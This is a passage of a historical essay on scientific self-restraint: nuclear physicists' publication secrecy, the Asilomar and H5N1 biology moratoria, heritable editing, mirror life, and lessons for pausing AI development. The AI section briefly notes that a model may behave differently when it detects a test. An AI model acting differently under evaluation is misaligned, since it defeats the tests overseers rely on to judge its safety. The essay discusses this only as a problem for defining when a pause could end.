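By January 1939 physicists knew that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus. Within weeks the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues not to publish follow-up results, because he feared that Nazi Germany would use them to build an atomic bomb. That attempt collapsed in April, but a second one in 1940 kept the most important American work on fission out of the journals until after the war. The physicists who withheld their papers still continued their research, and many of them went on to build the bomb.

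### The number Szilard wanted to keep secret

Splitting one nucleus releases too little energy to matter. A bomb or a power station needs a chain reaction, in which each split nucleus releases neutrons that split others. If each fission releases *ν* neutrons on average, and a share *f* of them causes another fission, then each fission leads to

*k* = *ν* × *f*

further fissions. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. At two neutrons per fission, more than half of them must hit another nucleus. At 3.5, about 29% is enough. Anyone who knew *ν* could therefore judge whether a chain reaction was worth pursuing.

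*Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs what happened next from letters, telegrams and interviews. At Columbia University in New York, Szilard approached Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist there, who had just fled Fascist Italy. Fermi answered "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction was unlikely, and Szilard later recalled that Fermi put the chance at about 10%. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10% was not remote if it meant they might die of it. Fermi also considered publication basic to scientific morality. Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down a speculative danger and Szilard by assuming the danger was real.

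By mid-March both had found that each fission releases roughly two neutrons. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, argued for secrecy. Fermi disagreed but accepted the majority's view and asked the journal to delay the papers.

Szilard's group then proposed a wider scheme. Physicists would keep sending papers to journals, which would record the date they arrived but delay printing them, so nobody would lose credit for a discovery. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Niels Bohr went along with the scheme, though he doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion or that anyone could keep such results from military experts. Leading British physicists and a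 rival group in Washington also agreed, which left the French as the main group that had not.

### Why the French published

Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris had already reported in *Nature* in mid-March that fission releases neutrons. Szilard had written to him on 2 February, but only to say that a cable might follow if American physicists agreed on secrecy. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie about his own fission research and did not mention secrecy. After weeks without a cable, the French assumed Szilard had dropped the idea.

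The cable finally arrived at the end of March. Weart gives several reasons why the French turned down its proposal. Joliot-Curie believed in open science. He and his colleagues expected nuclear power long before any bomb, and they needed the credit for discoveries to raise money for it. They doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact, which as far as they knew came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. They had also seen a news report suggesting that the Washington group had already announced the key result. That group had found only a few neutrons that appear seconds after fission and cannot sustain a chain reaction by themselves. Szilard explained this by cable, but Joliot-Curie answered that he would publish.

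Later in April, Joliot-Curie wrote to Szilard that he agreed in principle, but that an agreement would work only if it covered every laboratory able to study the question. He was willing to hold back if the others did, but Szilard had not given him enough assurance that they would. Weart suggests that the French might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them.

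The Columbia physicists then published too. George Pegram, the senior physicist who had to decide, concluded that secrecy was hopeless, partly because Rabi had found a physicist in Illinois who knew the results and had taken this as proof of a leak. The man was actually part of Szilard's network and had promised to keep quiet. In both Paris and New York, a mistaken belief that the secret was out helped end the scheme.

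The agreement not to publish failed because the French laboratory refused to join, although most of the others had accepted it. On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany warned their governments, and official research programmes began in both countries.

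### How Breit's committee worked

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but those in the neutral United States kept publishing. In February 1940 Szilard wrote a paper on how to build a reactor from uranium and graphite. He asked the *Physical Review* to delay it, and Albert Einstein told the White House that it would appear unless somebody wanted it held back. This was partly to get the government's attention. The government still declined to censor anyone, and in April an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

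Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, found a way. He had recently joined the National Academy of Sciences and used his place in its research council to propose a committee on publications. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, describes how it handled papers on uranium:

1. A journal editor who doubted whether a paper should appear sent it to Breit, directly or through the main committee's chairman.
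2. Breit usually circulated it to a subcommittee that included Pegram, the chemist Harold Urey and the physicist Eugene Wigner.
3. The members considered whether it was safe to publish, and Breit told the editor the outcome.

Harmless papers went ahead to publication. Breit planned to show sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers and eventually publish them with their original dates and a note praising their authors' public spirit. In *Gregory Breit*, an interview with Weart (1975), he recalled some initial scepticism. He described his subcommittee as one on isotopes to avoid mentioning uranium, and because some people were prejudiced against Szilard, he left him out.

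The system had an early failure. In late May Louis Turner of Princeton wrote a paper predicting that uranium-238, the common form of uranium, would absorb neutrons in a reactor and eventually turn into a new element that could undergo fission. This element, later named plutonium, offered the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard persuaded Turner to withhold the paper. But on 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had observed the first step of Turner's process. They had not seen its connection to fission, and a voluntary system can stop only the papers that an author or editor recognises as dangerous.

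Protests from as far away as Britain helped settle the argument in favour of secrecy. Within weeks Breit's committee controlled all American publication on fission. Ernest Lawrence, who headed the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed this six months earlier but the country was now practically at war. Smyth calls the scheme very successful and stresses that it was entirely voluntary. The committee soon had little to do, because most physicists had moved into war work.

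Physicists whose papers were withheld eventually got credit for them. In 1946 the *Physical Review*'s editor sent 18 withheld letters and articles for publication, according to APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024). Two of them, on the discovery of plutonium, had reached the journal in early 1941. Glenn Seaborg was an author of both and McMillan of the first, and the two men shared a Nobel Prize for this work in 1951. Szilard had worried more about young physicists, whose careers could suffer from a missing publication, and had suggested paying them extra. Publishing the papers later with their original dates cost less, but it couldn't help anyone who needed a publication during the war.

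### Whether the secrecy slowed Germany

The best-known claim that secrecy mattered concerns graphite. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Heavy water works well but was extremely scarce. Graphite, a form of carbon, was much easier to obtain, but nobody knew whether it absorbed too many neutrons.

In the spring of 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that graphite absorbed very few neutrons. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure, and Fermi lost his temper. Pegram then made the same request, and Fermi complied. In January 1941 Walther Bothe in Heidelberg measured much higher absorption, and German physicists turned to heavy water, but they never had enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. *Piles of piles* (2020), a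 comparison of wartime reactor programmes, says Bothe's experiment had "profound consequences" for the German effort.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, argue that Germany's problem was its graphite. They recalculated the wartime measurements with modern data. Absorption here is in millibarns, a measure of how likely an atom is to capture a passing neutron, and the last column expresses the impurities as the amount of boron that would have the same effect:

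| Material | Absorption (millibarns) | Boron equivalent (parts per million) |
|---|---|---|
| German Siemens graphite | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| Ordinary American graphite (AGX) | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| American nuclear-grade graphite (AGOT) | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Pure carbon | 3.2 | – |

Bothe tried to allow for impurities by burning his graphite and testing the ash, but much of the boron escaped during burning, so he blamed the carbon itself. American physicists had the same problem that month. They solved it in 1942, mainly because a Pennsylvania oil company produced unusually pure petroleum coke, the raw material for graphite. A test pile of graphite made from it brought *k* to 0.995 that May, just short of a chain reaction.

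If Bothe had seen Fermi's withheld figure, he would have had reason to suspect that his sample was impure. But Wilhelm Hanle in Göttingen detected the boron within months. By February 1942 the German army knew about it and still rejected graphite, because it thought purer carbon was practically impossible to make. American coke had stopped arriving in January 1940, and German steelmakers were also short of coke. Germany might have looked harder for a better supply if it had known in 1940 that pure carbon worked, but withholding the figure probably made less difference than Weart suggests.

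The case for secrecy may be stronger for other results, such as Turner's route to plutonium. This was a new idea rather than a measurement, and a rival could have used it without unusually pure coke. It is still hard to say how much his silence delayed rivals, since a capable physicist elsewhere could have had the same idea.

### What the silence gave away

Stopping publication can also reveal secret work. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron. Flerov later searched foreign journals for responses and found none. The leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were secretly working on a weapon, and in 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

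Igor Golovin, a colleague of the physicist who went on to lead that programme, later said that the lack of any American response helped convince the Soviets. The bookseller's blog JF Ptak Science Books quotes him from a history by Herbert York. The Soviets also had evidence from spies in Britain, who were already sending reports.

American physicists did little to conceal that they were withholding research. A wartime item in TIME reported that the country's scientific bodies had announced "voluntary censorship", and that the *Physical Review* now came out once a month instead of twice. A rival could infer from the silence that the work existed and that Americans took it seriously, though not how to do it. For a government deciding whether to start a programme, knowing that the work exists and is taken seriously can matter more than knowing how to do it. Breit's committee could have reduced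 the problem only by letting more harmless papers through, and there were fewer of those once most physicists had left for war work.

### Building the bomb

Withholding results may have slowed other countries, but it did not slow the United States and was never meant to. Smyth notes that the same small group around Szilard led the early efforts both to restrict publication and to get government support for research. Szilard and Fermi later designed the first reactor, which started up in Chicago in December 1942, and Teller and Wigner also joined the bomb project.

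Fear of Germany explains why physicists both withheld results and worked faster. A physicist who thinks a rival may build the bomb first has reason to keep results from that rival and to speed up their own work. In *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, the historian Mark Walker finds it difficult to imagine the United States spending so much on the bomb without credible reports of a German project.

The work did not slow when fear of a German bomb disappeared, which suggests that fear was not the only motive. By late 1944 it was becoming clear that Germany had no bomb. The Polish-born physicist Joseph Rotblat then left the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, and he is usually described as the only scientist to quit the project for reasons of conscience. He agreed to tell colleagues that he was leaving for personal reasons, so his example could hardly influence anyone. Richard Feynman, who stayed, later reproached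 himself for not reconsidering after Germany's defeat. Breit, who had moved to other war research because he expected the bomb to come too late for the war in Europe, thought that many of the project's scientists had professional reasons for staying, since they could pursue work that interested them and build their post-war careers.

Objections were more common at the Chicago laboratory. The laboratory had largely solved its main problems, so its scientists had begun to discuss what nuclear weapons would mean after the war, according to CERN Courier. In June 1945 seven of them, led by James Franck, signed a report asking the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place before using it on Japan. A panel of four leading physicists, including Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, advised that they saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. In July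 Szilard and 69 others signed a petition against using the bomb unless Japan had been publicly offered terms and refused them. The petition did not reach President Truman before the attack on Hiroshima. *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, notes that Szilard had also been instrumental in starting the project.

The Chicago scientists had finished most of their work, which gave them time to object but left them little to withhold. They might have had more influence in 1942, when the army needed them badly, but at that time they still feared a German bomb.

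### Whether German physicists held back on principle

After the war, some German physicists claimed that they, unlike the Americans, had held back from building a bomb. The best evidence on this is a set of secret recordings from Farm Hall, a country house where Britain held ten German scientists in the summer of 1945. Walker reports that when they heard about Hiroshima on 6 August, several at first refused to believe it. They then discussed whether they could have built a bomb themselves, and mentioned the cost, the Allied bombing and their belief that nobody could finish one during the war. Werner Heisenberg, the most famous of them, said they would not have had the "moral courage" in 1942 to ask the government for 120,000 workers.

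They did not discuss whether they had wanted to succeed until then. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker said they had failed because "all the physicists didn't want to do it, on principle". Otto Hahn, who had helped to discover fission, replied that he did not believe this but was thankful that they had failed. Erich Bagge called it absurd for Weizsäcker to say that, and added that it might be true of him but not of all of them.

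Some of the relief was probably sincere. Heisenberg said he had been glad "at the bottom of my heart" to be working on a reactor instead of a bomb. But that relief doesn't show that the scientists caused the failure, and the conversations Walker describes contain no account of a wartime agreement to hold back. A simpler explanation is that the army judged in 1942 that the work would not decide the war and handed it to the civilian education ministry.

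### Advice against the hydrogen bomb

In 1949, after the first Soviet atomic test, the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to rush development of the hydrogen bomb. No one yet knew how to build this weapon, which could be hundreds of times more powerful than the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. Oppenheimer chaired the advisory committee, and all eight members present advised against rushing.

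They disagreed about the conditions. Six thought the United States should unilaterally commit never to build such a weapon, and hoped its example would help to limit war. Fermi and Rabi called the weapon evil in any light, and proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought other countries could probably detect a test, so the pledge might work even without inspectors.

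Truman overruled them on 31 January 1950. The Physics Today article *About Secrecy* (1950) observed that debates about the bomb's morality usually ended with the conclusion that it must be made if possible. Fermi himself worked on it at Los Alamos that summer. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a weapon with thermonuclear fuel in August 1953.

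Nobody can know whether the pledge would have worked. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet weapon, later wrote that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness and carried on. His account is strong evidence against the majority's hope of leading by example, but weaker evidence against a pledge whose violation the other side could detect.

### The pledge against missile-defence money

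The largest organised refusal by American physicists came in peacetime. In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to shield the country from nuclear missiles. Two years later physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois began collecting signatures for a pledge not to seek or accept funding from the programme. By 1986 about 6,500 academic scientists and engineers had signed, including more than half of the faculty in the twenty leading physics departments.

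The pledge did not stop the research. The programme's managers still received far more proposals from universities than they could fund, and most of the money went to weapons laboratories and defence contractors, where few people had signed. The programme's annual budget rose from about $1.4 billion in 1985 to more than $3 billion in 1987. Signers who would not have applied anyway gave up little. The pledge probably had more effect as evidence to Congress that many experts considered the shield unworkable. Congress repeatedly granted less than Reagan requested.

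### Why the secrecy held in 1940

Breit's plan resembled the one that had failed a year earlier, and several of the same people supported it. But by June 1940 German troops were defeating France, which made the danger of Hitler getting a bomb more concrete to American physicists. The plan also came from a national scientific body instead of a few refugees. It needed far fewer people to agree, because nearly all important American physics papers went through one editor, John Tate of the *Physical Review*. The war had already ended open publication of this research in the other main countries, so no foreign laboratory was left to undermine the plan by publishing, as Joliot-Curie's had.

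These conditions helped physicists keep information from an enemy, but did not give them control over whether the work went ahead. Once the government wanted a weapon, it could pay for laboratories, recruit willing researchers and overrule advisers who objected. Rotblat's departure removed one physicist from a project that employed thousands, and the missile-defence pledge left the government with plenty of other researchers to fund. The nuclear record is therefore much stronger evidence that scientists can agree to keep secrets from a rival than that they can stop a project their own government wants.

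## Biologists' moratoria, from recombinant DNA to mirror life

In July 1974 eleven American biologists asked scientists around the world to stop certain experiments in the new field of recombinant DNA. They asked for more than Szilard had, since he asked physicists only to keep their results out of print. Scientists in the field complied for seven months. Biologists have since tried to hold back several other kinds of work, with mixed success.

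Researchers make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from different organisms and joining the pieces. A bacterium that receives this DNA copies it when it multiplies, and may also make whatever the DNA codes for, such as human insulin.

### From one postponed experiment to a moratorium

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He planned to put the hybrid into *E. coli*, a bacterium that commonly lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, phoned Berg to object, as Fredrickson recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). Berg consulted other colleagues and postponed the *E. coli* step.

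The technique soon became much easier. In June 1973, at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, Herbert Boyer described an enzyme that cut DNA so that pieces from different sources would stick together. On the last morning, the remaining participants voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. In the letter, the meeting's chairs, Singer and Soll (1973), warned that some hybrid molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public. They asked for a committee to study the problem but did not ask anyone to stop the work.

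The Academy turned to Berg. By then researchers were asking his Stanford colleague Stanley Cohen for plasmids, the small rings of DNA that can carry new genes into bacteria. Time's *DOOMSDAY* reports that some of them were planning the same kind of tumour-virus experiment Berg had given up. "I was really shocked," he recalled. His restraint had not stopped others from planning similar experiments, so in April 1974 he and a small group of colleagues decided to appeal to everyone in the field.

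Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists to defer two types of experiment:

- giving bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not already have
- joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria or other cells

The 1974 letter "Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules" asked researchers to think carefully before putting animal DNA into bacteria, but not to stop. It asked them to defer certain other experiments until scientists had tried to evaluate the hazards and had settled the main questions to some extent. The letter acknowledged that the danger was only potential and that the deferral would mean losing some worthwhile experiments. It proposed an international meeting early the next year to discuss the hazards.

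### How Asilomar replaced the moratorium

About 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg chose whom to invite. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA and had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted to end the moratorium without strict rules. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months.

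Sydney Brenner, a British molecular biologist, led a discussion of a way out of the argument. If researchers used bacteria and plasmids that could not survive outside the laboratory, an escape would do little harm. The conference combined this "biological containment" with physical barriers, and matched the precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels:

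| Estimated risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from species that do not normally exchange genes | Restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that creates fine droplets |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from mammals or animal viruses into bacteria | Gloves, lower air pressure than outside, weakened bacteria |
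| High | Some experiments that could make a germ more dangerous | Air locks, showers, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

Some experiments remained off limits, including work with DNA from highly dangerous germs or with toxin genes, and cultures of more than ten litres if the product might be harmful.

Volume matters because even good biological containment lets a small fraction of bacteria survive. For some riskier experiments, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) later required that no more than one in 100 million weakened bacteria could preserve the added DNA outside the laboratory. A dense culture contains about a billion bacteria per millilitre. If a whole culture escaped, up to 100 bacteria would therefore survive from ten millilitres, and up to 100,000 from ten litres.

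On the last morning a large majority backed Brenner's wording: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." Only four or five people voted against the organisers' final statement, including Watson and Cohen, who had signed the letter that began the moratorium. The next day an NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

The NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976. They applied only to research the NIH funded, but other federal agencies also adopted them and most companies complied voluntarily, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982). The NIH loosened the rules as researchers learned more. At a 1977 meeting, experts largely dismissed the fear that *E. coli* K-12, the standard laboratory strain used in about 80% of studies, could turn into a dangerous gut germ. The NIH eased the rules at the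 end of 1978, lowered the containment requirements for many K-12 experiments in 1980, and exempted research with the strain in 1981.

By 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated, and Berg and Singer (1995) wrote in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that they knew of no documented harm to public health from the technology. The scientists who had called the risk negligible turned out to be right. But nobody had the evidence to show this in 1974, and the moratorium paused only a narrow set of experiments, for only a few months.

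### Why biologists kept to it

Berg and Singer say that scientists "universally observed" the moratorium, and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* makes the same claim. Nobody inspected laboratories, and Berg and Singer had helped to organise the conference, so this is not an independent finding. It is still plausible, because a scientist who broke the moratorium would have gained credit only by publishing, which would have exposed the breach.

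The field was also small, and its leading laboratories knew each other's plans and often depended on each other for materials. This did not guarantee that researchers would keep their commitments. Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, had earlier persuaded the agency to share certain hybrid viruses only with researchers who signed a promise to take precautions, and Fredrickson notes that some of them broke it. Compliance with the moratorium was easier to check, because it was clear which experiments it covered.

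The NIH funded much of the research in the United States and some in Europe, so laboratories that ignored its guidelines risked losing their grants. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, the biochemist Erwin Chargaff saw a conflict of interest in letting the agency that funded the work also regulate it.

Few people had much money at stake yet. Cohen and Boyer did apply for a patent on the technique in 1974, the year they signed the letter, according to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*. But Boyer did not co-found the biotechnology company Genentech until 1976, and the first product, human insulin, reached patients in the 1980s. Restraint became harder once several teams were racing to clone the insulin gene. In 1977 *Science* reported that researchers at Boyer's university had broken the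 guidelines by using a plasmid before the NIH certified it. They had destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved plasmid.

Finally, the scientists knew when they would reconsider the moratorium. A researcher in July 1974 could expect a decision early in 1975, and waiting until then was a smaller sacrifice than giving up a line of research indefinitely.

### What Asilomar left out

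Critics say the organisers kept the hardest questions off the agenda. The historian Susan Wright, in an email quoted in Biosafety Now's *spineless again*, says they had to exclude future military, industrial and medical uses because the conference was meant to support voluntary controls under the NIH. Berg and Singer acknowledge that the organisers deliberately left out the ethics of genetic engineering, saying that time was short, such applications were still speculative, and the possible danger to public health was more urgent.

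That is a reasonable reply about engineering human embryos, which was decades away. It is weaker about weapons, since someone could deliberately make the same resistant bacteria that the scientists feared making by accident. The defence is that the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already banned such weapons, which is the reason the NIH's advisory committee gave in 1982 for declining to add its own ban. However, the Soviet Union had signed the convention and was secretly developing biological weapons anyway. A debate at Asilomar might have drawn attention to the problem, but it probably would not have stopped that programme.

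A related criticism is that the scientists wanted to avoid legislation. *CRISPR Democracy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that scientists narrowed the question to the technical risks they knew best, and so shaped which kinds of regulation society could consider. The record partly supports this criticism. The Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg warned at Asilomar that strict recommendations might turn into law. Lawyers then described the liability and outside regulation that scientists could face, and Fredrickson writes that this made participants more determined to reach agreement. The activist group Science for the People sent a letter asking them to extend the moratorium until the public could take part in the decision, but the conference never formally discussed it.

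Berg and Singer count the absence of restrictive national laws among the benefits of the scientists' openness. They also point out that the first rules were strict and that guidelines could change as knowledge grew. Asilomar did not prevent public debate. City councils held hearings, and members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979, though none became law. A wish to avoid legislation does not show that the scientists' caution was insincere, because a scientist who feared both an epidemic and a clumsy law had two good reasons to support strict rules.

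An anniversary essay carried by the Center for Genetics and Society argues that this kind of self-regulation can protect scientists' autonomy for a while but has eventually made the public suspicious of them.

### The pause in bird flu research

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. The teams wanted to learn whether it could cause a pandemic and which changes to watch for in nature. Critics feared that the altered virus could start a pandemic through an accident or terrorism.

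On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on experiments that might make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals. They wanted time to explain the benefits of the work and to let governments review it. The pause lasted a year. Its end point was much vaguer than Asilomar's because it depended on decisions by many governments, and the researchers kept waiting for them.

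When the researchers ended the pause in January 2013, they said work should resume only in countries that had decided on safety conditions. The United States, which funded much of the work, had not yet done so. No clear breach of the pause became public. But it began after the most controversial experiments had been done, and journals published both papers in 2012, so the pause delayed further studies without keeping the original findings secret.

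The US government began a second pause in October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories. It stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to spread, and asked researchers with other funding to pause voluntarily. Francis Collins, then head of the NIH, later said that the pause had initially stopped 21 projects and that the agency had exempted ten of them. The funding pause ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for such work. By early 2019 US officials had approved new H5N1 experiments by both original teams.

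Few companies wanted to pay for the research, so the government could halt most of it without a ban. The second pause lasted three times as long as the first, and the researchers had less control over it.

### Heritable genome editing

From 2012 onwards, CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, made it much easier to edit the genes of a human embryo. A child born from an edited embryo would pass the changes on to later generations. In 2015 a group that included Berg and his Asilomar co-organiser David Baltimore published an article in *Science* that strongly discouraged any attempt to make such heritable changes in patients, but not laboratory research. An international summit that December said clinical use would be irresponsible until scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus" about the application.

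Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha (2015), in *Human genetic engineering demands more than a moratorium*, objected that calls by experts could not replace wider public debate. *The role of scientific self-regulation for the control of genome editing* (2017) was more hopeful and treated the meeting behind the *Science* article as a successor to Asilomar. But unlike Asilomar's rules, the 2015 statements set conditions without saying who would decide whether anyone had met them.

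In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. He wanted to make them resistant to HIV, although doctors already had safe ways to prevent infection from the father. He had published ethical principles for such work in a journal that later retracted them. Several American scientists had known about his plans, and some had advised him against going ahead, but none spoke out publicly.

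He Jiankui's university dismissed him. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. It also convicted two colleagues. China then made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. In 2019 Berg and 17 others called for governments to adopt a global moratorium of perhaps five years. Scientific academies instead set up an international commission to work out how clinical use might proceed. Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha considered this premature in *Democratic Governance of Human Germline Genome Editing* (2019), because it let one expert body set the agenda for everyone.

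He Jiankui's experiment shows that a moratorium is easy to break when the work takes few resources. He needed only embryos, a small team and a cooperative fertility clinic. Punishment may have deterred others, since no one else has credibly reported the birth of a gene-edited baby, but commercial interest is growing. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive announced raising $30 million to study whether heritable editing could be made safe. The same year three organisations in cell and gene therapy, one of them an industry group, called for a ten-year moratorium on using heritable editing.

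### Stopping before mirror life exists

Many biological molecules come in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. Natural proteins consist of left-handed building blocks, and natural DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium, which nobody can make yet, would reverse both.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life, unless strong evidence showed that it would be safe. Immune systems and natural predators recognise bacteria largely by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants while escaping most of their defences. The scientists thought that building one would take at least a decade. Some of them had wanted to try, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had been working towards a mirror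 cell and stopped when she understood the danger.

"Confronting risks of mirror life" asked funders to state that they would not support attempts to create mirror bacteria. It did not object to making individual mirror molecules, which could be useful as long-lasting drugs and cannot reproduce. In 2025 scientists discussed the proposal at meetings in Paris and Manchester, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells, which UNESCO cannot enforce. Researchers disagree about which work to restrict. A mirror ribosome, the machinery that would make mirror proteins, could help to produce drugs but would also be a step towards a living mirror cell.

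The moratorium on mirror bacteria should be easier to keep than the one on heritable editing. Scientists can get most of the expected medical benefits without making mirror bacteria, which would threaten their makers as much as everyone else. But nobody has yet been able to make a mirror bacterium, so the moratorium's success so far is little evidence that scientists will keep to it once they can.

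| What people stopped | Who agreed | How long | Who broke it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two types of recombinant DNA experiment | Eleven American scientists proposed it, and the field accepted | Seven months, 1974–75 | No known case | Strict guidelines that the NIH later relaxed |
| Making H5N1 spread more easily in mammals | 39 flu researchers | A year, 2012–13 | No known case | Research resumed under new conditions |
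| Work to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | The US government, as funder | Three years, 2014–17 | No known case; the NIH exempted ten projects | Special review before funding |
| Births from edited embryos | Leading scientists, in non-binding statements | Since 2015 | He Jiankui, 2018 | Prison, a new Chinese law and further calls for a moratorium |
| Creating mirror bacteria | 38 scientists at first, some of whom had hoped to build them | Since 2024 | Nobody can do it yet | Meetings and a UNESCO recommendation |

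### Which conditions AI shares

Advocates of restraint in AI have often looked to these cases. MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, published a case study by Katja Grace of Asilomar and its possible lessons for AI. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute held an AI conference at Asilomar itself. Under the resulting principles, developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, but the principles did not name any work to defer. When the institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, it gave human cloning, germline modification and gain-of-function research (which includes the H5N1 experiments) as examples of technologies that society had already paused.

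Those examples are weaker support for a voluntary pause by companies than they may seem. Many countries ban human cloning and heritable editing by law, and the longest pause in gain-of-function research happened because a government withheld funding.

Frontier AI resembles the biology of 1974 in having few participants. Only a handful of companies can afford the largest training runs, and their researchers know each other. In this respect AI is better placed for restraint than heritable editing, which a small team could carry out with a cooperative clinic. This advantage may shrink as training a model of a given ability becomes cheaper.

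The biggest difference is that AI companies are funded by investment and sales, so no public funder can set conditions for the whole field as the NIH did. InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering* recalls a 2008 essay in which Berg foresaw this problem and doubted that an event like Asilomar could happen again. He warned that scientists at public institutions had to act early, because once company scientists dominated a field it would "simply be too late". By this standard, the chance for an Asilomar on AI had passed before most of today's frontier AI companies released their first products.

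The end point of an AI pause is also harder to define. Biologists could test whether a weakened bacterium survived outside the laboratory and compare the result with a numerical limit. AI researchers have no agreed test that would show a more capable model to be safe, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. OpenAI has proposed holding capabilities below a threshold until monitoring improves, but someone would still have to define sufficient monitoring. Without such a definition, a pause could end whenever a company lost patience, or continue after the danger had passed.

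Biologists also gave up very little. They kept doing most of their research during the recombinant DNA moratorium, and mirror-life researchers can still make mirror molecules. For an AI company, however, a more capable model is the main product. The training pauses of 2026 were narrower than a general halt, and so more like the biologists' moratoria, but they still affected work the companies expected to make money from.

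In February 2025 scientists returned to Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference and discussed biological weapons, mirror life and the use of AI in biology. Matthew Cobb, a biologist and historian who attended, notes in *Money and murder* (Cobb, 2025) that company representatives took part in the 1975 meeting. His report on the anniversary, *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Cobb, 2025), credits genetic engineering and Asilomar with the insulin that many people now use. A moratorium is easier to defend afterwards if it leads to useful products, and AI companies could defend a pause the same way if it let them build more reliable models.

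AI developers could come closest to the biologists' position by deferring one narrow activity before it earns much money and agreeing in advance what evidence would let them resume. Letting AI models design their successors without human direction is a plausible candidate. But companies already benefit from the steps that lead to this. If METR is right that AI assistance explains most of Anthropic's recent acceleration, the company would give up much more by holding back than Adamala did by abandoning her mirror cell.

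## Holding back papers and models

Several AI companies were withholding finished papers and models years before any of them paused training. Withholding is usually easier than stopping work because the company keeps what it has made, but for the same reason it often does little to slow capability work. It slows other developers if they needed the finding, and it slows the company itself if lost sales leave less money for research. Otherwise it only limits who has the capability.

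### How OpenAI released GPT-2

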